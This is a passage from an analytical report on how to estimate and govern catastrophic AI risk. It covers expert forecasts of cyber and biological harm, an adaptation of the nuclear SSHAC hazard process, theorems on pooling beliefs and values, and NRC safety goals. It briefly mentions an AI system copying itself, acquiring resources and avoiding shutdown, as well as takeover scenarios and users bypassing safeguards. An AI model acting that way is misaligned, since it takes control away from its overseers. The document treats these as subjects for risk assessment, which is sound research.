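| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% average chance of catastrophe. With new measures, the average chance was still at least 5% for every risk. The researchers did not specify the measures, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

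These averages show little about how much the experts disagreed. The study's 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the spread of opinion. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedent. They published the data, so a regulator could look at the individual answers before relying on the average.

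The study used medians for other questions, which asked experts to rate on five-point scales who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus only if more than 60% of experts chose the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. They did not set a consensus test for the probabilities of harm.

The definition of catastrophe also makes the headline figures hard to compare with a risk threshold. Anterola and colleagues use a cybercrime estimate of $500 billion a year. If AI added 4% to that for five years, the added losses would total $100 billion without a single dramatic event. An expert who counted losses this way could reasonably give a high probability of catastrophe, while another who imagined a million deaths gave a low one. The scale also had no category for a $50 billion loss, because "severe"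 financial harm stopped at $10 billion.

Adding up the 24 probabilities also would not give the total risk, because the categories overlap and, as Saeri and colleagues warn, the catastrophes are probably correlated. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5% if the less likely ones happened only alongside the most likely one, but 85% if the 18 most likely were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the combined probability.

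### Narrow questions or one broad one

Experts in the cyber studies give estimates for individual steps in a scenario, while those in the Delphi study give estimates directly for whole categories of harm. Murray and colleagues give arguments for both approaches when they explain how far to break down a scenario.

They argue that narrow questions are easier to answer because people can estimate one self-contained step instead of weighing many factors at once. Most benchmarks also test narrow skills, so it is easier to match them to individual steps. The answers show where attackers are most likely to fail, so defenders can concentrate their efforts there. Experts can also see where they disagree. For example, two experts who give different totals may disagree only about the number of attackers.

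Broader questions can be better because an expert may know how often attackers get into a network without knowing how they do it. If researchers ask about each method separately, they will miss some that an expert judging the overall outcome may have allowed for. Experts answering narrow questions may also imagine different methods, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. Narrow questions also take more work because there are more of them.

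SaferAI splits a step until an expert can reasonably estimate it, but leaves it whole when there are data on the outcome and not on the methods. This compromise is sensible, but it doesn't produce a figure for total risk. Murray and colleagues say decision-makers would ideally have such a figure to compare with their risk tolerance, but making the scenarios detailed enough to estimate required the researchers to give up breadth.

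They suggest working out how much of a wider category each scenario represents and scaling the risk threshold to match. If the threshold for all cyberattacks were $1 billion of added harm a year and one scenario represented a tenth of the category, the threshold for that scenario would be $100 million. But the nine scenarios showed no uniform pattern in how much AI helped attackers, so a company can't safely assume that the attacks it hasn't modelled would behave like the one it has.

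Neither side's argument settles the matter, and both kinds of question are useful. Narrow questions suit a capability threshold because the answers show which skill would change the risk, which gives evaluators something to test. A broad question helps check the total. If an expert's separate answers imply a yearly probability of one in 1,000 but the expert says one in 50 when asked directly, either the model omits important routes to harm or the expert hasn't thought through the steps.

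### Biological risk: a median and a missing number

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about deliberate or accidental human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% if those models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory.

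The median expert did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025. The condition attached to the 1.5% risk estimate was therefore met years early, but this did not invalidate the estimate, because the institute had asked about timing and risk separately. A single question about the risk in 2026 would have combined the two judgements, and nobody could have corrected one without the other. The medians do not show how much the experts disagreed.

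In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common minimum thresholds that any company could adopt or exceed, and a shared way of measuring them. They chose the inputs for their illustrative cyber figures themselves, without consulting a panel, so their calculation reflects expert disagreement only through the uncertainty in published estimates, such as the cost of cybercrime.

The researchers used the same structure for biological risk as for cybercrime, but proposed no number because they found the evidence too thin. For cybercrime, they had estimates of worldwide damage, reports of losses, and tests in which AI agents attacked a simulated company network, but there is much less evidence on biological attacks. They still considered the method useful for identifying missing evidence.

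The absence of attacks puts only a loose upper limit on their probability. If a certain kind of attack had a 1.5% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 47% chance of seeing none in 50 years. A record that long could not reliably distinguish between the Forecasting Research Institute's figures of 0.3% and 1.5%.

The two results are compatible because a panel will nearly always produce a median, even when there is too little evidence to choose between its members' answers. The institute's figures are a reasonable summary of what informed people believed, and the fivefold increase is a good reason to take precautions. But anyone who wanted to write 1.5% into a regulation would have to explain why the median expert was more likely to be right than the others.

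### Too few experts for too many questions

The cyber studies show that suitable experts are scarce. Fewer than half of the experts approached for the pilot attended, and about a fifth of those approached for the later panel agreed to take part. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. They expect biology to be harder still, because fewer people know both biology and AI.

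The same people also tend to reappear across studies. At least three participants in the pilot, Asher Brass, Omer Nevo and Adam Swanda, also co-authored the later cyber study. This is understandable in a small field, but agreement between the two studies would be weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected panels.

Twenty-two specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance met in 2026 to discuss what was holding AI risk modelling back. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) combined that discussion with their own later analysis in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They point out that the EU's code of practice requires companies to use "state of the art" methods to model serious risks, although nobody agrees on what those methods are. They also list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an obstacle to using networks of linked probabilities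 like SaferAI's.

Jackson and colleagues list the use of several models as an open question. They compare two existing approaches, SaferAI's scenario method and a network of linked probabilities used to set risk thresholds. Running both could reveal errors caused by the structure of either one, but would help less if both relied on the same few experts and benchmarks. Three of the workshop paper's eleven authors also worked on SaferAI's cyber models, so the comparison is not fully independent.

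## Could a seismic-style study be run for a frontier AI model?

Nobody appears to have run a SSHAC study of an AI model, or published a proposal for one. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It adapts the method nuclear engineers use to calculate the chance of core damage from the sequences of events that could cause it. Assessors follow a workbook to produce a report card of estimated risks, which is different from representing the range of views in a field.

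NRC says the SSHAC process could also suit tsunamis, volcanoes and other natural hazards, although practitioners have too little experience with these to write detailed instructions. NRC divides every natural hazard into a source, a path and a site. The rough equivalents for a biological attack are the people who might attempt one, the steps they would have to complete, and the society they would attack. The study sketched here is an illustration, and all its numbers are hypothetical.

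### A study of one biological question

Suppose a government pays for a Level 3 study to estimate how much releasing a new model, with its planned safeguards, would raise the chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people in the next year. Under the NRC's rules, the sponsor decides what the study must deliver and when, but doesn't intervene once the work has started.

Seismic studies have separate teams for earthquake sources and ground motion. A study of an AI model could similarly have an attacker team and an assistance team. The attacker team would estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how skilled they are. The assistance team would estimate how much the model would help them and whether its safeguards would hold. Each team would have at least five members, drawn from virology, epidemiology, terrorism research and AI testing, who would act as both evaluators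 and integrators.

The proponents would disagree with one another. One might argue that novices will keep failing because a chatbot can't give them practical laboratory skill, and another that models already supply much of that skill by troubleshooting experiments. A security researcher might argue that determined users will get past the safeguards. A historian of terrorism might reply that hardly any group has wanted to start an epidemic.

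Resource experts would present the evidence in the shared database, such as results of trials with novices, tests of the model with and without its safeguards, records of attempts to bypass those safeguards, and histories of past attacks and failed weapons programmes. Five reviewers would follow the study from the project plan to the closure letter.

The logic tree might have three main forks:

| Question | Lower branch (weight) | Higher branch (weight) |
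|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an attack without the model | 1 in 10,000 (0.5) | 1 in 1,000 (0.5) |
| Chance if attackers could use the model freely | 1.2 times as high (0.6) | 5 times as high (0.4) |
| Effect of the safeguards | Prevent 90% of the increase (0.7) | Prevent none of it (0.3) |

On the lowest path, the model raises the yearly chance by 1/10,000 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 in a million. On the highest, the increase is 1/1,000 × 4 × 1, or 4 in 1,000. Across all eight paths, the mean increase is about 3.5 in 10,000 and the median is 2 in 100,000.

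The teams can also use the tree to decide what to study next. The mean differs by a factor of ten depending on which branch is right about attacks without the model, and by the same factor for the safeguards. For the help the model gives, it differs by a factor of 20, so if the teams could run only one new experiment, a better trial of that help would be a sensible choice.

The weights at one fork may have to depend on the branch taken at another. For example, attackers have more reason to try to break a model's safeguards if the model would help them a great deal. Suppose the teams put the chance that the safeguards prevent nothing at 0.6 if the model is very helpful and 0.1 if it isn't. The overall chance is still 0.3, but the mean increase rises from 3.5 to 5.8 in 10,000.

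### Evidence that few people may see

The NRC wants every evaluator to have all the relevant data and the final report to be detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the calculations. Both are difficult for a frontier AI model. A developer will be reluctant to give a dozen academics an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and a report that explained exactly why one kind of attack is easier than another could help someone carry it out.

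The evaluators could get security clearance and use the model at a secure site. METR's review of Anthropic shows that a developer will sometimes open its non-public records to outsiders. Involving proponents would be harder, because they may attend only one workshop and can't usefully argue about a trial they haven't seen. The teams could test proponents' claims against the restricted data in private, but then the proponents couldn't respond to the findings.

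The teams could publish the forks, the weights and a general account of their reasons, and put the sensitive evidence in an annex for the regulator and the reviewers. This would lose much of the value of a SSHAC study, because only people with clearance could trace an estimate back to its assumptions and challenge it, as the Swiss regulator did. A government would therefore need a second group of cleared experts who had played no part in the study.

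### Finding evaluators without a stake

The NRC does not automatically disqualify people with conflicts of interest. It advises projects to record conflicts and to keep any single organisation from dominating a team. It requires reviewers to serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. These rules suit a field in which most specialists have worked for a power company.

A seismic study's safeguards against bias may be too weak for AI. The NRC says the best way to counter common biases, such as anchoring, is to tell experts about them, but it treats deliberate attempts to influence the result as a separate problem. A warning about anchoring is not enough for an evaluator whose shares would lose value if the government delayed a release. Researchers whose funding or reputation depends on AI being dangerous also have a stake, though usually a smaller financial one.

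The simplest solution is to use developers' employees as proponents and resource experts but not as evaluators. They could explain the model and argue that it is safe without helping to decide how much weight each view gets. This would work fairly well for biological risk, because most virologists and epidemiologists don't work for AI companies. It would work much less well for a study of whether a model could escape human control, because many of the people who understand that question best work for developers.

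There may not be enough willing experts. Two teams of five and a panel of five reviewers would need 15 people. If experts accepted at the same rate as for SaferAI's larger cyber study, the organisers would have to approach about 72, and they would be asking for far more of their time. A SSHAC study would take weeks of each evaluator's time, whereas the earlier cyber pilot by Murray and colleagues was a single two-hour online workshop. It offered experts $200 and gave them 15 minutes for each puzzle, including five minutes of discussion. The pilot also put people from the same organisation in different discussion groups, a simple precaution that a larger study could copy.

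### What counts as a defensible view?

Seismologists who disagree about a fault still use the same hazard equation, and they mostly agree on what would count as evidence. AI researchers share much less in methods and standards of evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to how quickly the technology changes.

Wisakanto and colleagues give a more basic reason. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system also doesn't follow fixed rules that its designers chose. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself". They therefore ask assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.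 Broad bands better reflect how little anyone knows, but if a risk threshold falls in the middle of a band, the assessment won't show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

*But experts don't all agree about the risks*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, a campaign against superintelligence, treats the disagreement itself as a warning. Three scientists shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn of the dangers of superintelligence, and the third, Yann LeCun, dismisses those dangers. The page argues that experts in a mature field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. Immaturity is less reassuring in AI than it often is in other fields, because developers have built powerful AI systems without a settled theory of how they work. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, by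 contrast, were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon.

Without shared standards, a SSHAC team could exclude a scenario as indefensible even though half the field takes it seriously. The NRC's list of common biases includes overestimating the chance of an event because it makes a good story. One evaluator might see this bias in a detailed AI takeover scenario that another considers a careful argument.

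The biological study would have less trouble with this. A human attacker would be using the model as a tool, and much of the attacker's work would be laboratory work that biologists can judge by ordinary standards. The teams would find it harder to judge what attackers intend and whether success in a trial means success in a real attack.

The informed community of the original SSHAC process might also be more worried about AI risk than a poll of AI researchers would suggest. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But this could be because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. A better test would have worried and unworried experts study the same arguments.

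### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the subject. All the concerned participants were experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement or by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

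*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in which participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

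| Median chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate started 250 times higher than the sceptics' and ended about 170 times higher. The debate had little to do with this narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

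The institute found no sign that misunderstanding explained the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. It also asked them to look for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best cruxes was whether the evaluators now known as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

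Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. The groups differed over when AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the expectation that the world would change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments that depended on several theoretical steps. The concerned group trusted such arguments more and started from the example of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

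The groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The median forecast was 30% among sceptics and 40% among concerned participants. The two questions differ in both the period and the harms they cover, so it isn't clear which difference explains the narrower gap.

These results give little reason to hope that discussion will narrow the range, but a SSHAC study doesn't depend on that. It needs experts who understand opposing arguments well enough to say how much of the field could reasonably accept them. The participants understood the opposing arguments, but the project didn't test whether they could make that judgement, because it didn't ask them what distribution an informed community would hold. A sceptic and a concerned participant might have agreed on that distribution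 without changing their own minds.

An integration team would still have to weight the two positions. With equal weights, the mean chance of catastrophe is about 10%. It falls to about 2% if the concerned position gets a tenth of the weight, and to 0.3% if it gets a hundredth. After eight weeks of debate, the team would know why each side believed what it did, but would have little basis for choosing between those weights. Evaluators would also bring their own expectations about how fast the world changes, and requiring them to be impartial won't remove those.

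This was a small project, and the institute chose people because they disagreed, so a typical group of experts might reach closer agreement. Biologists discussing how well a novice could use a model would also have more evidence than people discussing human extinction.

### Years for a study, months for a model

Most of the higher-level seismic studies that Hanks and colleagues reviewed took three or four years. AI models change much faster than earthquake faults, which stay nearly the same over that time. Anthropic published its assessment of a newer model within days of METR's review of an older one. If a developer released a major model every four months, a two-year study of one model would end six releases later.

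The NRC's partial solution is to separate what many sites have in common from what is particular to each. In a "phased regional study", a Level 3 or 4 team builds a general model for a large area, and smaller studies later adapt it to individual plants. These smaller studies can be Level 2, which requires no workshops. One regional study produced a model of earthquake sources for the United States east of the Rocky Mountains.

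For biological risk, the shared study would cover the potential attackers, the stages of an attack and the strength of public defences. It would estimate how the risk rises as a model can give more help and as its safeguards get weaker. When a developer finished a new model, a small team would only need to find out how capable it was and how well its safeguards worked. Every developer would use the same assumptions about attackers, and the few available experts wouldn't have to repeat the work for each company.

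NRC also describes an "integrated" version, in which the teams study several sites at once. For AI, several developers could submit their models together. This would take longer at the start, but evaluators could compare the models directly, and no company could easily claim that a rival had been evaluated more leniently.

Unlike a new nuclear plant, which doesn't change the earthquake hazard at existing plants, a new AI model can change the risk from every other model. If attackers can already get similar help elsewhere, one more release adds less risk, even though the total risk may be much higher. The shared study would therefore need regular updates, and regulators would need to consider the total risk as well as each model's contribution.

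The study would also have to cover models much more capable than today's. The NRC doesn't let analysts extend a finished hazard curve to rarer events than the study considered, because the team might have chosen different seismic models if it had known those events mattered. An AI developer would likewise need a new study if its model was more capable than anything the evaluators had considered.

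Under NRC's rules for updating a study, a small team starts with a quick check at Level 1. It looks for new data and methods, and for changes in the study's inputs, its mean result and the reasoning behind it. It also compares the new result with what the plant can withstand and with the target for acceptable risk. There are five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What NRC means by it | Possible AI equivalent |
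|---|---|---|
| No update | The study still represents the defensible range | A new model's test results fall within the range already studied |
| Correct | Fix a non-technical error in the documents | The same |
| Refine | Adapt a regional study to one site | Add a new model's capabilities and safeguards |
| Revise | Change the parts affected by new information | A trial shows that novices can do something evaluators thought required training |
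| Replace | Start again at Level 3 or 4 | An actual attack contradicts the study's main assumptions |

A Level 1 check might take weeks, which would fit between a model's final tests and its release. But the NRC has no explicit rule for how large a change must be before an update is required, and leaves this to expert judgement. A company with a launch date would have a reason to call a change minor. A regulator could prevent this by setting triggers in advance, such as any evidence that doubles the mean or moves it across the risk threshold.

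A full study for every model is therefore unrealistic, but a shared study with quick updates is plausible for biological risk. The first edition would still take a year or more, and governments would have to make decisions in the meantime.

### Reporting a range without a study

Two international bodies already summarise expert opinion without anything like the SSHAC process. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but the writers control the content. The report comes out about once a year, with shorter updates in between, so it keeps up with the technology much better than a seismic-style study could.

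The report generally describes disagreement in words, without building a distribution. The 2026 edition noted that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. That is useful to a regulator, but nobody can compare it with a limit of one in 10,000 a year. The report also highlights an "evidence dilemma", which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) summarises: early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. *The Singapore Consensus* recommends structured methods such as probabilistic risk assessment as part of the answer, and notes that they are not yet common in AI.

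The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is older and more formal. It uses fixed terms for probability, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. It separately rates its confidence in a finding by the quality of the evidence and the extent of agreement. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

The IPCC's 2007 report, which used this process, projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC judged that scientists understood it too poorly to estimate. The report disclosed the omission and said that it was not giving an upper bound, but many readers remembered 59 centimetres as the worst case. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had drawn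 attention to the expected outcomes and away from the extreme ones, and that policymakers now needed a fuller account of the uncertainty more than another consensus.

The 2021 report handled the problem better. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. Part of the evidence came from a 2019 study by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, who asked 22 specialists about the ice sheets and weighted their answers with Cooke's classical model. In their high-warming scenario, the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise was above 2 metres.

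*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, learn from the IPCC and organise something similar. It concedes that most AI researchers have never worked on building consensus, and says the aim isn't to make them agree on everything. According to the paper, government AI summits often lack the scientific standing that NeurIPS already has. But many of the leading researchers at NeurIPS work for developers, so the conference would face the same conflicts of interest as a SSHAC study.

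An AI report could follow the IPCC's 2021 treatment of sea level. For biological risk, it could give the range that most experts accept, then separately describe worse outcomes that they can't rule out, with the reasons and the level of confidence. If the report left out a danger because nobody knew how to estimate it, it would need to say so beside the headline figure, since that may be the only part that policymakers remember.

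## Can judgements of acceptable risk be combined like estimates of fact?

Pooling and the SSHAC process are both designed for questions that have a right answer, even if nobody will ever learn it. How much risk to accept is a different kind of question. The usual argument that experts have no special authority over it runs as follows:

1. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what people gain by taking the risk, and who would suffer.
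2. Specialists know more than other people about how likely the harm is.
3. That knowledge doesn't make them better at weighing the harm against the gain.
4. People deserve extra say on a question only if they are better at judging it, or if those affected have given them the authority to decide.
5. Specialists therefore deserve no extra say over how much risk to accept, unless those affected have given it to them.

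The claim that specialists are no better than other people at weighing harm against gain is the easiest to attack. A doctor who has treated radiation sickness knows better than most voters how bad it is. But that is a reason for the doctor to describe it to voters before they decide, not to decide for them. Some philosophers think there are experts on moral questions, but moral expertise is not why virologists are picked for panels.

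### Where facts and values mix

A more serious objection is that the question experts answer is never purely factual. Before a panel can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, someone has to define "catastrophe", and the definition contains value judgements. The Delphi survey of 272 experts put a million deaths in the same category as $100 billion of losses, which equates one death with $100,000. California's SB-53 uses 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, which equates to $20 million a person. An expert who estimates the probability of a "catastrophe" has accepted one of these exchange rates, probably without noticing.

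Values can also affect how much evidence a scientist demands. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't accept a hypothesis without deciding how strong the evidence must be, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others act on it. His reply works fairly well for a panel that only gives probabilities, but less well for a SSHAC team, which has to decide whether a view is defensible enough to keep. A team that worries more about missing a disaster than about a false alarm may keep views that another team would drop.

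The objection shows that values enter an assessment before the experts start work, but that doesn't give virologists authority over those values. Whoever is responsible for setting the risk tolerance can define catastrophe. The experts can also estimate the chances of different death tolls and losses, and let others decide which outcomes count as catastrophic.

### Two advisers who agree for different reasons

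Suppose a government ignores this advice and asks two advisers, Anna and Ben, for both the probability that releasing a model would cause harm and a judgement of how bad that harm would be. Both advisers count the model's benefit as 1.

| | Chance of harm | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Averages of their chances and losses | 0.255 | 25.5 | about 6.5 | No |

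Both advisers approve the release, but a government that averages their probabilities and losses separately will reject it. This looks like a plain mistake because it violates the Pareto principle, which most economists accept. The principle holds that if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too.

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that the principle fails when people agree on a choice but not on the reasons for it. Mongin imagines a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some people expect it to sweep away the country's old way of life, and welcome that. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without changing anything important. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and thinks that an organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge should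 give it no weight for or against the bridge.

Anna and Ben's agreement seems spurious in the same way. If evidence showed that Ben was right about the chance of harm, Anna's expected loss would be 25 and she would oppose the release, as she would for any chance above 0.02. Ben would never oppose it, because his loss is no larger than the benefit even if the harm is certain. They agree only because Anna thinks harm is less likely than Ben does. A government could discover this by asking each of them whether they would still approve if the other were right about the probability.

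The government's next step depends on what the losses mean. If they are forecasts of damage measured in money, Ben could be right about the chance and Anna about the damage. As with the steps of an attack, averaging each number separately is reasonable if knowing who is right about one doesn't help predict who is right about the other. In that case, the government should reject the release.

If Anna and Ben expect the same events but differ over how bad those events would be, no evidence can show that either is right about the loss. The government can still pool their probabilities, which gives 0.255. Anna's expected loss is then about 12.8 and Ben's is about 0.26, so Anna would now oppose the release but Ben would still support it. The original unanimous "yes" hid this disagreement about values.

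Averaging the losses wouldn't resolve it, because values have no common scale. A probability of 0.5 means the same for everyone, but the numbers for losses depend on the choice of unit. Anna and Ben both set the benefit at 1. If they had set the loss at 1 instead, which would be equally valid, the benefit would be 0.02 for Anna and 1 for Ben. The average benefit would then be 0.51 and the expected loss 0.255, so the government would approve the release, even though neither adviser had changed their mind. To choose between the two calculations, the government would have to decide whether Anna thinks the harm is enormous or the benefit is tiny, and it can't tell which from her answers.

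### What the theorems rule out

The trouble isn't peculiar to this example. In the standard theory of rational choice, a person has a probability for each possible state of the world and a utility, a number for how good each outcome would be, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether a group could work like this too. They required that:

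- the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values;
- when all the members hold the same belief, the group holds it too;
- the group never chooses an option if another would suit its members better (the Pareto requirement).

They proved that a group can meet all these requirements only if its beliefs come from a single member, whatever the others think. Economists call that member a dictator. In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish found a similar result for two people. If the two differ in both probabilities and values, the only positions that fit the theory and respect everything they agree on are the two they started with.

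Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a similar result using the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, a standard foundation for the theory. If the group must follow every strict preference that all its members share, one member must dictate either the group's probabilities or its utilities. If the group must also follow any preference that some members hold while the rest are indifferent, no rule works. Both results assume, roughly, that no member's views are a blend of the others'. Without this condition, other solutions may exist.

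The conflict arises only when people differ in both beliefs and values. If everyone on a panel has the same values, averaging their probabilities never overrules a choice they all support, because the group's expected utility is the average of theirs. Adding up their utilities causes no conflict either if they all accept the same probabilities. This is a good reason to agree on probabilities before arguing about values.

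Economists have tried to avoid this result, mostly by weakening the Pareto principle. Mongin considers applying it only when people agree on the rankings of both probabilities and utilities behind their choice. The proof then fails because it depends on applying the principle to at least one genuine agreement and one spurious one. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that with a suitably modified principle, society can average beliefs and utilities separately. A government that did so could reject the release that Anna and Ben both approved without being inconsistent.

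Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also wants the group to update properly on new evidence. Under some mild conditions, the only rules that then work take an ordinary average of values but combine beliefs geometrically, as the logarithmic pool does. With equal weights and the benefit set at 1, this gives a chance of harm of about 0.09 and an expected loss of 2.3, so the government still rejects the release. Letting people give a range of probabilities instead of a single number doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respect for people's tastes even when everyone has the same range.

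Unanimity can mislead even about a purely factual question. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, then put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Anyone who has drawn a white ball will think there is a 90% chance that the other person hasn't, and will answer "probably odd". If both say this, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even. A linear pool of their estimates would put the chance of "even" at only 10%. The problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers and think again, which is another argument for letting experts share their evidence before anyone pools their estimates.

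The theorems are an obstacle for a committee that wants to decide as if it were one rational person. They are much less of an obstacle for a government that takes probabilities from experts and values from elsewhere, provided that it doesn't treat its advisers' unanimous approval as binding. *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) similarly argues that collective belief is a problem of knowledge and social welfare a problem of ethics, so there is no reason to expect one theorem to solve both.

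### How nuclear regulation divides the work

In US nuclear regulation, specialists estimate how often a reactor might melt down or release radiation. The members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, decide how much of that risk is tolerable.

For decades, nobody answered that question directly. The regulator made cautious assumptions about accidents, and no method existed for calculating a reactor's risk until 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a specialist committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety recommended numerical goals, and in 1980 it drafted a trial set. The NRC's history distinguishes the technical work of estimating risk from the "predominantly social and political task" of setting the criteria.

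The draft contained many value judgements. It set limits on the risk of early death that were five times stricter than those on the risk of dying from cancer years later. It also raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so one accident causing 100 early deaths counted as much as about 250 accidents causing one each. Research on reactors could not show that 1.2 was the right power. The draft also proposed spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to prevent an early one.

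The NRC then held two workshops in 1981 with participants from industry, universities and public interest groups. At one, it asked "what degree of safety is mandatory or desirable" separately from its questions about data and methods. It invited public comment on a proposal in 1982, ran a two-year trial of a revised version from 1983, and adopted its final policy in 1986.

The policy's two general goals are that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that their risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways of generating electricity, and not a significant addition to other risks. The NRC attached numbers to these:

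| Risk | Level |
|---|---|
| Prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person within a mile of the site | At most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents |
| Fatal cancer from the plant's operation, for people within 10 miles | At most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes |
| A large release of radioactive material (a guideline for staff to examine) | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year, on the mean estimate |
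| A large-scale core melt (in the 1983 trial only) | Normally less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

If about 5 in 10,000 people die in other accidents each year, reactor accidents may add no more than 5 deaths per 10 million people. The 1986 policy left out the core-melt figure, but the advisory committee recommended the next year that staff use it as a supporting objective. Under Commission policy, these figures are "goals" rather than strict legal limits, and the NRC doesn't use them as the sole basis for licensing a plant.

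The two roles were never completely separate, since specialists wrote the first draft of the goals. But the commissioners made the final decision, after hearing from people who disagreed with the specialists. They also made choices that hazard calculations could not settle, such as dropping a rule from the trial policy that compared the cost of each safety improvement with the deaths it would prevent.

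An AI regulator couldn't simply copy these goals. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 policy because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Many AI thresholds are mainly about deliberate attacks, so they would have to cover the kind of risk that the NRC couldn't quantify.

A public authority's tolerance for risk can also change. According to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026 to abandon a principle that had minimised people's exposure to radiation for 50 years. But people who object to the proposal know which agency to challenge.

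### What people say about AI risk tolerance

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest survey on how to set AI thresholds, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, in September and October 2024. They invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

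| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
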